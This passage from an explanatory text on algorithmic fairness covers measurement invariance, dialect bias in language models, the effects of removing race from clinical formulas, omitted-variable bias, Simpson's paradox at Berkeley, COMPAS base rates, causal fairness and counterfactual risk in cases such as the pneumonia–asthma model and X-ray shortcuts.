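Psychologists who use a questionnaire in several countries check it for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same value of the target respond in the same way whatever their group. In symbols, with X for the response, T for the target and G for the group,

P(X | T, G) = P(X | T).

Name rarity fails this test. Among real users, 3% of group A and 60% of group B have rare names.

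For a questionnaire, a common approach is to assume that a person's answer to a question is on average

X = a + bT,

and to test whether a and b are the same in each group. Suppose T is the severity of a person's depression, b is 0.5 in both groups, and a is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, perhaps because people in group B complain of tiredness more readily. A clinic that treats everyone who scores 4 or more will treat people in group B from a severity of 4, but people in group A only from a severity of 6.

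The clinic could correct this with a separate threshold for each group, because the question still ranks people correctly within each group. If b differs between groups, the question is more informative in one group than in the other. Separate thresholds cannot make up for this, so the clinic may need different questions. Name rarity is an extreme case because it carries no information about fakes in group B.

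The main difficulty is that nobody observes T directly. Researchers usually infer it from several questions, assuming that at least some of them work the same way in every group. If every answer in group B were one point too high, the data would look the same as if people in group B were more depressed. An independent measure of the target can help distinguish the two explanations, as with the measures of healthcare need.

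A tester can hold a text's meaning fixed by rewriting it in another dialect. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the six models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Bad translations could have caused some of these differences, so the researchers translated the standard English version back into African American English. They kept only cases where the model's label stayed the same after this back-translation and native speakers found the result natural. For Google's Gemma 3, agreement between the two dialects rose only from 85% to 87%, so poor translation explained little of its inconsistency.

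### Separate thresholds and separate models

The website in the naming example could set a different threshold for group B, but this would help only if the website stopped using names there. With rarity as its only feature, it can suspend nobody in group B, everyone with a rare name, or everyone. In the last two cases, only 4% of the suspended accounts would be fake. To do better, the website needs a feature that helps distinguish fake accounts from real ones in group B, such as how quickly a new account sends messages. It also needs either a separate model for group B or a single model that includes group as an input.

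To use separate models, the site has to know each person's group. Asking people creates a sensitive record that someone could leak or misuse, and guessing produces mistakes. If the site mistakenly put a random 10% of group B's real users in group A and suspended those with rare names, it would wrongly suspend about 58 people, far fewer than 576. Those users would have no obvious way to find out what had happened.

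A separate model may also treat people as typical of a group when they are not. Sap and colleagues note that many African Americans do not use African American English in every situation, or at all. A platform that chose a moderation model by a user's race would therefore often choose the wrong one. Choosing by the dialect of each post would be more accurate, but the platform would still be guessing about the author.

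Hardt raises other objections. Minorities overlap and have no clear boundaries, so it may be unclear which model to use for a person. Acting on a protected attribute such as race may be objectionable in itself, and may also be unlawful, depending on the country and the decision. A single model that learns both patterns avoids some of these problems, but Hardt notes that finding the right combination of two simple rules can be much harder for a computer than finding either one. Modern neural networks can often learn such combinations.

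### Local labelers and recorded disagreement

When the labels are wrong, a separate model trained on them will repeat the error. The platform can instead hire labelers who know the dialect or live in the country. This costs more, especially for languages with few speakers, and gives the work of reading abuse to people from the groups it targets.

Local labelers do not always agree with each other. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers judged whether 2,000 examples kept their meaning in translation, and all three agreed 91% of the time. Judging offense is more subjective. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48.

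A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a post that three of five labelers call offensive gets the same label as one that all five do. The dataset Chance and Chang used keeps every labeler's answer. A developer can use such data to train a model to predict the share of people who would object to a post, then send posts with a predicted share near one half to a human moderator.

The builder should also record which group each labeler belongs to. Otherwise the model learns the share of objectors among whoever labeled the posts. If three-quarters of the labelers are from country A and the rest from country B, it would predict 65% for the post that offends 80% of people in A and 20% in B, which is wrong in both countries. With a separate prediction for each country, the platform could remove the post in one and leave it up in the other. If it applies one rule worldwide, it has to decide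 whose judgment counts, however accurate the predictions are.

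## Deciding whether to use race, sex and other sensitive attributes

A builder who wants separate models for cultural groups needs a record of who belongs to which group. Many builders instead delete race, sex and other sensitive attributes from the data, believing that a system cannot be biased if it has no access to them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of Stanford course notes, calls this belief the "folk theory of fair machine learning".

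### How weak clues add up

Suppose half of a website's users are women, and 60% of the women but only 40% of the men have visited a certain page. Guessing that everyone who visited the page is a woman and everyone else is a man will be right 60% of the time. With several such pages, the best guess is that anyone who has visited more than half of them is a woman.

| Number of pages | Correct guesses |
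|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

These figures assume that the pages are independent, meaning that among people of the same sex, visiting one page doesn't change the chance of visiting another. In practice, visits are correlated, so it takes more pages to reach the same accuracy, but a browsing history can contain thousands. Sometimes a single input is enough, as with a program mentioned in *Classification* that predicts sex very accurately from photographs of the retina.

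If the deleted attribute helps to predict the label, training will tend to reconstruct it from clues in the remaining data, and the new model may make nearly the same predictions as the old one. For example, Facebook built its "Special Ad" audiences tool to find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers without using attributes such as sex and age. A 2019 study by Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, cited in lecture slides by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), found that these audiences were as biased by gender as those built with the attributes, and almost as biased by age.

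Deleting the proxy features as well is rarely practical. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, an online textbook, points out that a builder cannot always foresee which combinations of features will reveal the attribute. Many proxies also carry useful information. Occupation, for instance, is correlated with sex but also helps a lender judge whether someone's income is secure.

### When leaving the attribute out does harm

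Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*). Suppose that among people with a certain record, 40% of men and 25% of women would reoffend, and 80% of these people are men. A model that doesn't use sex or any proxy for it will give them all a risk of 37%. If a court jails everyone above 30%, it will jail the women even though their actual risk is 25%, because the men's higher rate raises the women's scores.

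A model with hundreds of features might avoid this mistake by inferring sex from them. The harm is more likely when a formula has only a few inputs, as many medical formulas do.

### Race in clinical formulas

At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, because doing so would have reduced accuracy disproportionately for underserved groups.

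Supporters of removing race as a predictor argue that it is a social category and not a biological variable. Mensah (2026) repeats this view in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on the economics of equity, objects that supporters have not explained why a social category should be excluded as a predictor. It adds that researchers have done little to measure how removing race affects the disparities that supporters want to reduce.

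The kidney formula shows why the effect of removing race is hard to predict. Older versions gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function than other patients with the same test results. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, this overstated how well their kidneys worked and may have delayed specialist and transplant referrals. Removing race lowers Black patients' estimates, but doctors also use these estimates to set chemotherapy doses and decide who can join a drug trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a concern that Black patients could now receive too little chemotherapy or fail to qualify for trials.

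The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease leave race out, partly because readers might take it as a sign of genetic differences, but include a measure of deprivation in the patient's ZIP code as an optional input. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* presents a model that includes race. In its data, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimate that deleting race from the model would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. This is much less than the 15-point gap between the groups because the other features already account for most of that gap. Retraining the model without race might allow those features to account for some of the remaining 3 points too.

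### One lung formula, two uses

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The GLI-2012 equations also used race, and predicted lower values for Black patients. Their replacement, GLI-Global, averages across racial groups, and the American and European respiratory societies now recommend it for everyone.

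Suppose a man blows out 3.0 liters, and a clinic investigates anyone below 80% of the predicted amount. If the race-specific equations predict 4.0 liters for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man, the clinic will investigate him if he is white (75%) but not if he is Black (86%). Whether the clinic should use different standards depends on why the averages for Black and white people differ. If pollution and dangerous jobs have damaged Black people's lungs, a clinic that uses the lower standard will treat the damage as normal. If the difference comes from harmless variation in body shape, a clinic that uses the higher standard for Black people will send healthy people for tests.

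A race-free equation also makes an assumption about this, which Adibi and Sadatsafavi measure as

φ = (race-free value − Black value) / (white value − Black value).

They estimate that φ is 0.62 for Black adults, so using GLI-Global amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap. In the example, it would predict 3.5 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 3.81 liters, which puts the man at 79%, just low enough to be investigated. An earlier study led by Adibi attributed only 26.3% of the gap to social and environmental factors. An equation using that figure would predict 3.63 liters and put him at 83%. But 26.3% may be too low if the study missed some exposures.

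For diagnosis, much of the evidence favors the race-free approach. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that Black and white people with the same measured lung volume had the same risk of death. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a study of US transplant candidates suggesting that race-free equations may improve Black patients' access to donor lungs.

Comparing equations by how well they predict death can mislead, though. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that gave everyone the same expected lung volume, whatever their age, sex or height. Its AUC for death within ten years was 0.79, against 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for GLI-2012. Lung volume falls with age, and older people are more likely to die, so the bad equation probably did well because its scores partly reflected age.

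When employers test lung function, for example in firefighters, removing race from the equation can instead harm Black applicants. It gives them lower scores on average, which can keep them from getting a job. In 1978, US safety rules for work with cotton dust required a race adjustment to prevent this kind of discrimination. A hospital and an employer might therefore have good reasons to choose different equations.

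Shah and Patel (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, propose finding the factors that explain the difference between groups and using those instead of race. They studied 159,893 people. In populations outside the data used to build the equations, the new equations' average error was 19.3% lower for Asian people and 35.6% lower for Hispanic people than that of equations based on race.

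Patients seem more willing than doctors to keep race. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi helped to run, 75% were comfortable with a clinical calculator using race or ethnicity, but only 47% with one using a postcode. For lung tests, 40% preferred race-specific equations and 28% preferred race-free ones. In another survey, of 66 US lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% recommended the race-free ones. But between 22% and 43% of respondents to the first survey, depending on the formula, did not see themselves in the racial categories it used.

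### Comparing groups when a relevant fact is missing

Even if a model does not use race, an auditor needs to know people's race to compare how the model treats each group. The Social Security Administration supplied this information for the Federal Reserve's study of credit scores.

The comparison can still mislead if the auditor's data omit relevant information, a problem called omitted-variable bias. In an example from Jung and colleagues, loan officers consider payment history, but the auditor has no record of it. Suppose the officers refuse 60% of applicants who have missed payments and 10% of those who have not, regardless of group. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B have missed payments, the officers will refuse 20% of group A and 30% of group B.

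The formula is the one that explained the lender's misleading phone calls:

apparent gap = β₁ + β₂γ₁.

Here β₁ is the gap in refusals between the groups among applicants with the same payment history, β₂ is the effect of missed payments on refusals, and γ₁ is the difference between the groups in how common missed payments are. The officers treat applicants with the same payment history alike, so β₁ is 0, but the apparent gap is still 0 + 50 × 0.2 = 10 percentage points.

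The bias can also hide discrimination. If the officers refused applicants from group B 10 percentage points more often than similar applicants from group A, but missed payments were 20 points less common in group B and this lowered its refusal rate by 10 points, the apparent gap would be zero.

### Simpson's paradox at Berkeley

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) defines Simpson's paradox as a pattern that holds in a whole population but reverses in every part of it. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are a famous example that almost fits this definition. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The six largest departments together admitted 44% of men and 30% of women, but four of the six admitted a higher share of women than of men.

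| Department | Male applicants | Female applicants | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 520 | 25 | 60% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women applied to them. If the women had spread their applications across the six departments as the men did, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, about 51% of the women would have got in.

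Peter Bickel and colleagues analyzed the figures and concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. They blamed earlier stages of education for steering women toward crowded fields. The data do not include the applicants' qualifications, so they cannot establish whether the committees were fair. If the women who applied to department C were better qualified than the men, similar admission rates would be a sign of discrimination. The figures also do not show why so few women applied to departments A and B. If those departments had discouraged women from applying, a comparison within departments would not reveal it.

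### Controlling for the discrimination itself

Included-variable bias is the error of controlling for a factor that is not a legitimate reason for the decision and may itself be a means of discrimination. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which left few Black employees eligible. The court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's intent.

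Suppose that 60% of white employees and 20% of Black employees have diplomas, and the company promotes half of the employees with diplomas and nobody else. It will promote 30% of white employees and 10% of Black employees. An auditor who compares only people with the same education will find no gap, because the diploma rule causes the entire difference.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for the risk that the decision is supposed to address. They applied this to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. After stopping someone, officers could frisk them if they suspected a weapon. The method has three steps:

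- Use records of people who were frisked to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, from everything the officers recorded, including race.
- Compare how often police frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance.
- Calculate how far the result could change if officers had acted on something they did not record.

Among the people they stopped, police frisked 44% of white people, 57% of Black people and 58% of Hispanic people. The next table gives the odds of a frisk, which are the chance of being frisked divided by the chance of not being frisked.

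| What the comparison controls for | Odds for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Almost everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

Controlling for almost everything produced the smallest gap because it treated poor reasons for a frisk as valid. "Furtive movements", for example, were correlated with race but a poor sign of a weapon. Controlling only for risk gave a larger gap than controlling for nothing because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped.

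These estimates are subject to selective labels, because police found weapons only on people they frisked. Jung and colleagues therefore allowed for a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and they still found a gap. The method also needs a decision with one clear, measurable purpose, such as frisking people to find weapons, whereas a college may admit students for many reasons.

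### COMPAS and unequal base rates

An auditor can also compare error rates. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, had a higher false positive rate for Black than for white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of re-arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different base rates, meaning re-arrest is more common in one than in the other.

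A hypothetical tool for predicting reoffending is equally reliable in two groups by two measures. In each group, 70% of its flags are correct and it misses 30% of the people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Reoffend and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

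In general, if p is the base rate, c is the share of flags that are correct and m is the share of cases missed, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m).

With c and m fixed, the false positive rate must rise with the base rate. To lower group A's false positive rate to 13% without missing more cases, the tool would need to be right about 84% of its flags in group A. A flag would then be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, a yes-or-no classifier that makes false positive errors cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable positive and negative predictions across the two groups.

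A gap in false positive rates shows that people in group A who would not reoffend are more likely to be wrongly flagged, but it does not prove that the system uses race or applies a stricter standard to one group. The formula can also show when base rates do not explain the whole gap. If group A's false positive rate were 40%, with the same share of reoffenders missed, only 64% of flags in group A would be correct, so the tool would be less reliable for that group.

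Even when base rates fully explain a gap between groups, the system may still be unfair. The base rates for COMPAS are rates of re-arrest. If police are quicker to arrest people in one group for the same behavior, some of the difference in base rates comes from errors in the label rather than differences in behavior.

Comparing how often decisions turn out well can also suggest discrimination where a bank treats everyone alike. The economist Gary Becker argued that if loans to minority borrowers are repaid more often than other loans, the bank must be holding minority applicants to a higher standard. In a counterexample from Jung and colleagues, a bank approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. Black borrowers will repay more often, although the bank applies the same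 rule to everyone.

### Causal definitions of fairness

Error rates and repayment rates describe what happened to each group but not why. Causal definitions of fairness start from a diagram of what affects what. In the Berkeley case, one arrow runs directly from sex to admission, and an indirect path runs from sex through choice of department to admission. One definition counts only the direct arrow as discrimination, while another lets people decide which indirect paths are also unfair.

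Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Imagine that pay discrimination lowers every group B member's income by $10,000, and that incomes otherwise depend only on skill. A lender approves people who earn at least $50,000, and an applicant from group B earns $45,000. The calculation has three steps:

- Infer the applicant's skill from their income. It would earn $55,000 without discrimination.
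- Change their group from B to A, keeping their skill the same.
- Work out their new income, $55,000, and apply the lender's rule to it.

The lender would now approve the applicant, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. The lender could fix this by adding $10,000 to the income of everyone in group B, but it would have to know who is in group B, and the applicant would still have only $45,000 a year from which to repay the loan.

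The answer depends on the causal diagram, and the data may not be enough to determine which diagram is correct. Religion may influence how much education people get, or education may lead people to give up their religion. Changing an applicant's religion would change their education in the first case but not in the second.

### Can anyone switch a person's race?

Some statisticians object that race cannot be a cause in this sense. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, and no experiment can assign someone a race. A related objection is that race is partly made up of how society classifies and treats people, so it may be impossible to change a person's race while keeping the rest of their life the same.

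The problem arose in a lawsuit over admissions to Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert described an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission, and calculated that his chance would be 36% if he were white and 95% if he were African American, with everything else about him unchanged. But if he had grown up as a member of another race, he might have gone to different schools, done different activities and written different essays. When Harvard's expert chose different control variables, the disadvantage for Asian Americans disappeared.

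Experiments can change the signals of race that a decision-maker sees. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of the textbook that contains *Classification*, describes a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence that employers responded to the names, but some may have taken them as a sign of social class.

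Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, rejects Holland's rule. People can explain how the moon causes tides, although nobody can move the moon. Even on this view, the conclusions drawn from a diagram that includes race depend on how accurately it represents what race is and how race affects the other variables.

We can avoid this difficulty by asking only how each group fares when the decision-maker cannot see the attribute. *Testing discrimination in practice* suggests that a journal could hide authors' names from reviewers for a random half of its papers, then compare how papers by women fare in each half. The builder of an algorithm can train one model with race and one without, then compare their errors and decisions for each group on records kept out of training. This comparison requires a record of each person's race and a label that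 measures the target well in every group, but not a theory of race.

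## Separating the effect of past treatment from the risk itself

A feature that nobody objects to using, such as a patient's asthma, can also distort a model's risk estimates. This happens when past decision-makers treated people with that feature differently and the treatment changed their outcomes. Everyone has a recorded outcome, unlike with selective labels, but it reflects the treatment that person received.

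### The pneumonia case

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Among the 30% of patients that each model rated as safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

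One of the methods produced rules that people could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned it by penalizing a missed death more heavily than a false alarm. When the penalty was 30 times as heavy, the rules labeled 35% of the test patients low-risk, and 1% of those patients died, about the rate the project's doctors considered acceptable.

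On one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program also produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In slides from a 2017 talk, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

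Some invented figures show the danger. Suppose a hospital sent all its asthmatic patients to intensive care and gave everyone else ordinary care.

| | Patients | Would die without intensive care | Died in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 80 (8%) |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 990 (11%) | 990 (11%) |

A model trained on these records will predict a risk of 8% for asthmatic patients and 11% for everyone else. It will be well calibrated on records kept out of training. But if the hospital uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will send home the asthmatic patients, who are in the most danger, and at least 200 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 80.

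Deleting asthma from the data would not solve this. The model would then predict a risk of 10.7% for everyone, about half the asthmatic patients' true risk without intensive care. It might also partly reconstruct asthma status from other features, such as wheezing.

The Pittsburgh researchers knew their data had a gap. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both said they assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption does not hold for patients with asthma.

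The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they had no way to know what similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could easily change the weight.

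### The causal diagram

A causal diagram of the invented hospital has two paths from asthma to death. The direct path adds 9 percentage points to the risk, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The path through intensive care removes 12, because doctors send asthmatic patients there and the treatment lowers their risk. The model learns only the total, −3 points, which stays correct only as long as the hospital keeps treating asthmatic patients the same way.

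Asthma also confounds the effect of intensive care, because it influences both who gets that care and who dies. Intensive care saves 12 patients in 100, but comparing the 8% death rate in intensive care with the 11% rate elsewhere suggests that it saves only 3.

Like the diagram by Guerdan and colleagues, a real diagram would also include what doctors notice but do not record, such as how hard a patient is struggling to breathe.

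### Risk under a stated treatment

To decide who can safely go without intensive care, the hospital needs each patient's risk without it. Let T be 1 for patients who get intensive care and 0 for those who do not, and let Y⁰ be the outcome a patient would have if T were 0. An ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of death given the recorded features, which is 8% for asthmatic patients. The hospital needs

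P(Y⁰ = 1 | X),

which is 20%. Statisticians call this a counterfactual risk, because for many patients it describes something that did not happen.

Under three conditions, this risk equals the death rate among patients with the same features who did not get intensive care:

- Consistency: a patient's recorded outcome is the one that follows from the treatment they got, and does not depend on how doctors treated other patients.
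- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded features, those who got intensive care and those who did not would have had the same risk without it.
- Positivity: patients with each combination of features had some chance of not getting intensive care.

The invented hospital fails the third condition because it has no records of asthmatic patients outside intensive care. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 patients stayed out of intensive care and 10 of them died. The estimated risk of death without intensive care would then be 10%, half the true figure. This could happen if doctors kept only mild cases out of intensive care, and half of all asthmatic patients had mild pneumonia, with a 10% risk, while the other half had severe pneumonia, with a 30% risk. Recording severity would restore exchangeability and give the right answer for mild cases. But the hospital still could not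 estimate the risk for severe cases without intensive care, because all of its severe cases received it.

Even a correct risk estimate does not show which patients would benefit most from treatment. Suppose another group of patients has a 40% risk of death without intensive care and 38% with it. If the hospital gives its last 100 beds to these patients because they have the highest risk, it will save about two lives, whereas giving the beds to asthmatic patients would save 12.

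### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied this idea to more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which families to investigate. They trained one model on all the calls to predict whether the hotline would get another referral about the family within six months. They trained a second model only on families the county had not investigated, to predict whether there would be another referral without an investigation.

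Testing the second model is difficult because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers used doubly robust estimation. Suppose the county receives 100 similar calls and investigates 80. A model predicts that 25% of such families would have another referral without an investigation. That would be 5 of the 20 families who weren't investigated, but 8 of them have one. Each of the 20 represents five of the 100 families, so the 3 extra referrals count as 15, and the estimate rises from 25% to 40%. With enough data, this method gives the right answer if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated chances of investigation are correct.

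The first model scored better on the standard test, which uses recorded outcomes, and the second scored better on the doubly robust test. In a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome under both decisions, the wrong model also scored better on the standard test.

They then checked how each model scored children whom social workers later placed outside their homes. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the first model would miss nearly 50% of these children and the second 27%. The first model's AUC for predicting placement was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the second's was 0.62, which is still modest. This check assumes that social workers placed the children at highest risk. The exchangeability condition is also untestable here. It would fail if call workers acted on unrecorded details from the call that also predicted another referral.

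Ignoring past treatment can also distort a fairness audit. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, where every student who is tutored passes. Suppose 10 boys and 10 girls would fail without tutoring, and a model flags those 20. The 10 boys are tutored and pass, so they appear in the records as false positives and the model looks biased against boys. An audit should measure how often the model flags students who would have passed without a tutor, which never happens in this example.

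### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Anyone who followed up the asthmatic patients sent home would find that 20% had died, not the predicted 8%, and could discover the mistake. Other models cause harm while appearing to become more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy in patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects, and decides to keep treating only those with the best chance of surviving six months.

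Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumors live longer, and a hospital uses this prediction to withdraw radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors. Those patients benefit most from radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 60 | 60 |
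| Fast-growing tumor | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

A helpful model's AUC can also fall once the model is in use. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks, and a hospital uses a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug will prevent 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC will fall from 0.66 to 0.56. A reviewer who looked only at AUC would withdraw this model while keeping the harmful radiotherapy model.

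Checking calibration would reveal a change in both cases. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed anyone's treatment in a way that matters. But poor calibration does not show whether the change was good or bad, and retraining can hide the harm. A new model trained after the change would predict 20% survival and be well calibrated, which would seem to justify withholding radiotherapy.

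The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and no change in the mix of patients. They show that monitoring accuracy is not enough to rule out harm, yet US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance. The proofs do not establish how often hospitals use harmful models of this kind.

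*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how such a prediction could persist. Suppose a model predicts that certain stem-cell transplant patients have less than a 10% chance of survival, so a hospital stops offering them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their survival may then get worse. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

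A prediction can prevent people from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases where the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because they predict that a patient will die. Even if the patient would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm the prediction, but nobody can tell whether treatment would have saved the patient.

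*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would leave less data to learn from. The remaining data might also be unrepresentative, because doctors who continue treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome may have seen some reason for hope.

### When better predictions do not improve outcomes

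Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive model is a change of policy, which institutions should judge by its effect on people's lives. One of their examples of poor prediction is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one outside test, the model missed 67% of sepsis patients while producing alerts for 18% of all patients.

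In other cases, the problem may be how people use a prediction. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout suggested little or no benefit to students. In an earlier trial, the system estimated the right quantity, the effect of treatment, and showed caseworkers which job program was likely to help each jobseeker most, but they largely ignored the recommendations.

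A data-driven advising program at Georgia State University was more successful, raising graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The trial tested the program as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gain came from better predictions and how much from the extra advice.

### Hospital markings in X-rays

A feature can also predict an outcome without affecting it, because a third factor influences both. For example, X-rays from different hospitals often have different markings or come from different machines. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than another, a model can use these differences to predict pneumonia. Researchers call this a shortcut. It stops working when someone uses the model at a hospital where the markings or machines aren't linked to pneumonia in the same way.

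In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images by source alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia. A neural network trained on images from both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those two sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana. Another network could tell Mount Sinai and NIH images apart more than 99.9% of the time.

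The researchers then varied the share of pneumonia cases at the two training sites. When the shares were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training sites. When one site had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better at the training sites but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, since the rest of the setup stayed the same.

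A similar fault affected early models for detecting COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) reports that most published models had used a popular collection of X-rays from children aged one to five as examples of people without COVID-19. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing adults from children.

A model's predictions can also depend on doctors' decisions about whom to test. In the pneumonia data, most patients had no recorded result for a blood test of kidney function, and Caruana and colleagues found that their model gave these patients a lower risk. Doctors probably had not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, the model could no longer use a missing result to identify lower-risk patients.

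Developers often miss shortcuts because, as *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) notes, they usually test a model on images from the same source as the training data. In 2025, Alloula and colleagues found that the source of an image still mattered for their skin model. Results at new hospitals are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one sepsis system that worked at a second location, and the Epic model, which performed poorly in outside tests.

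### Comparing the remedies

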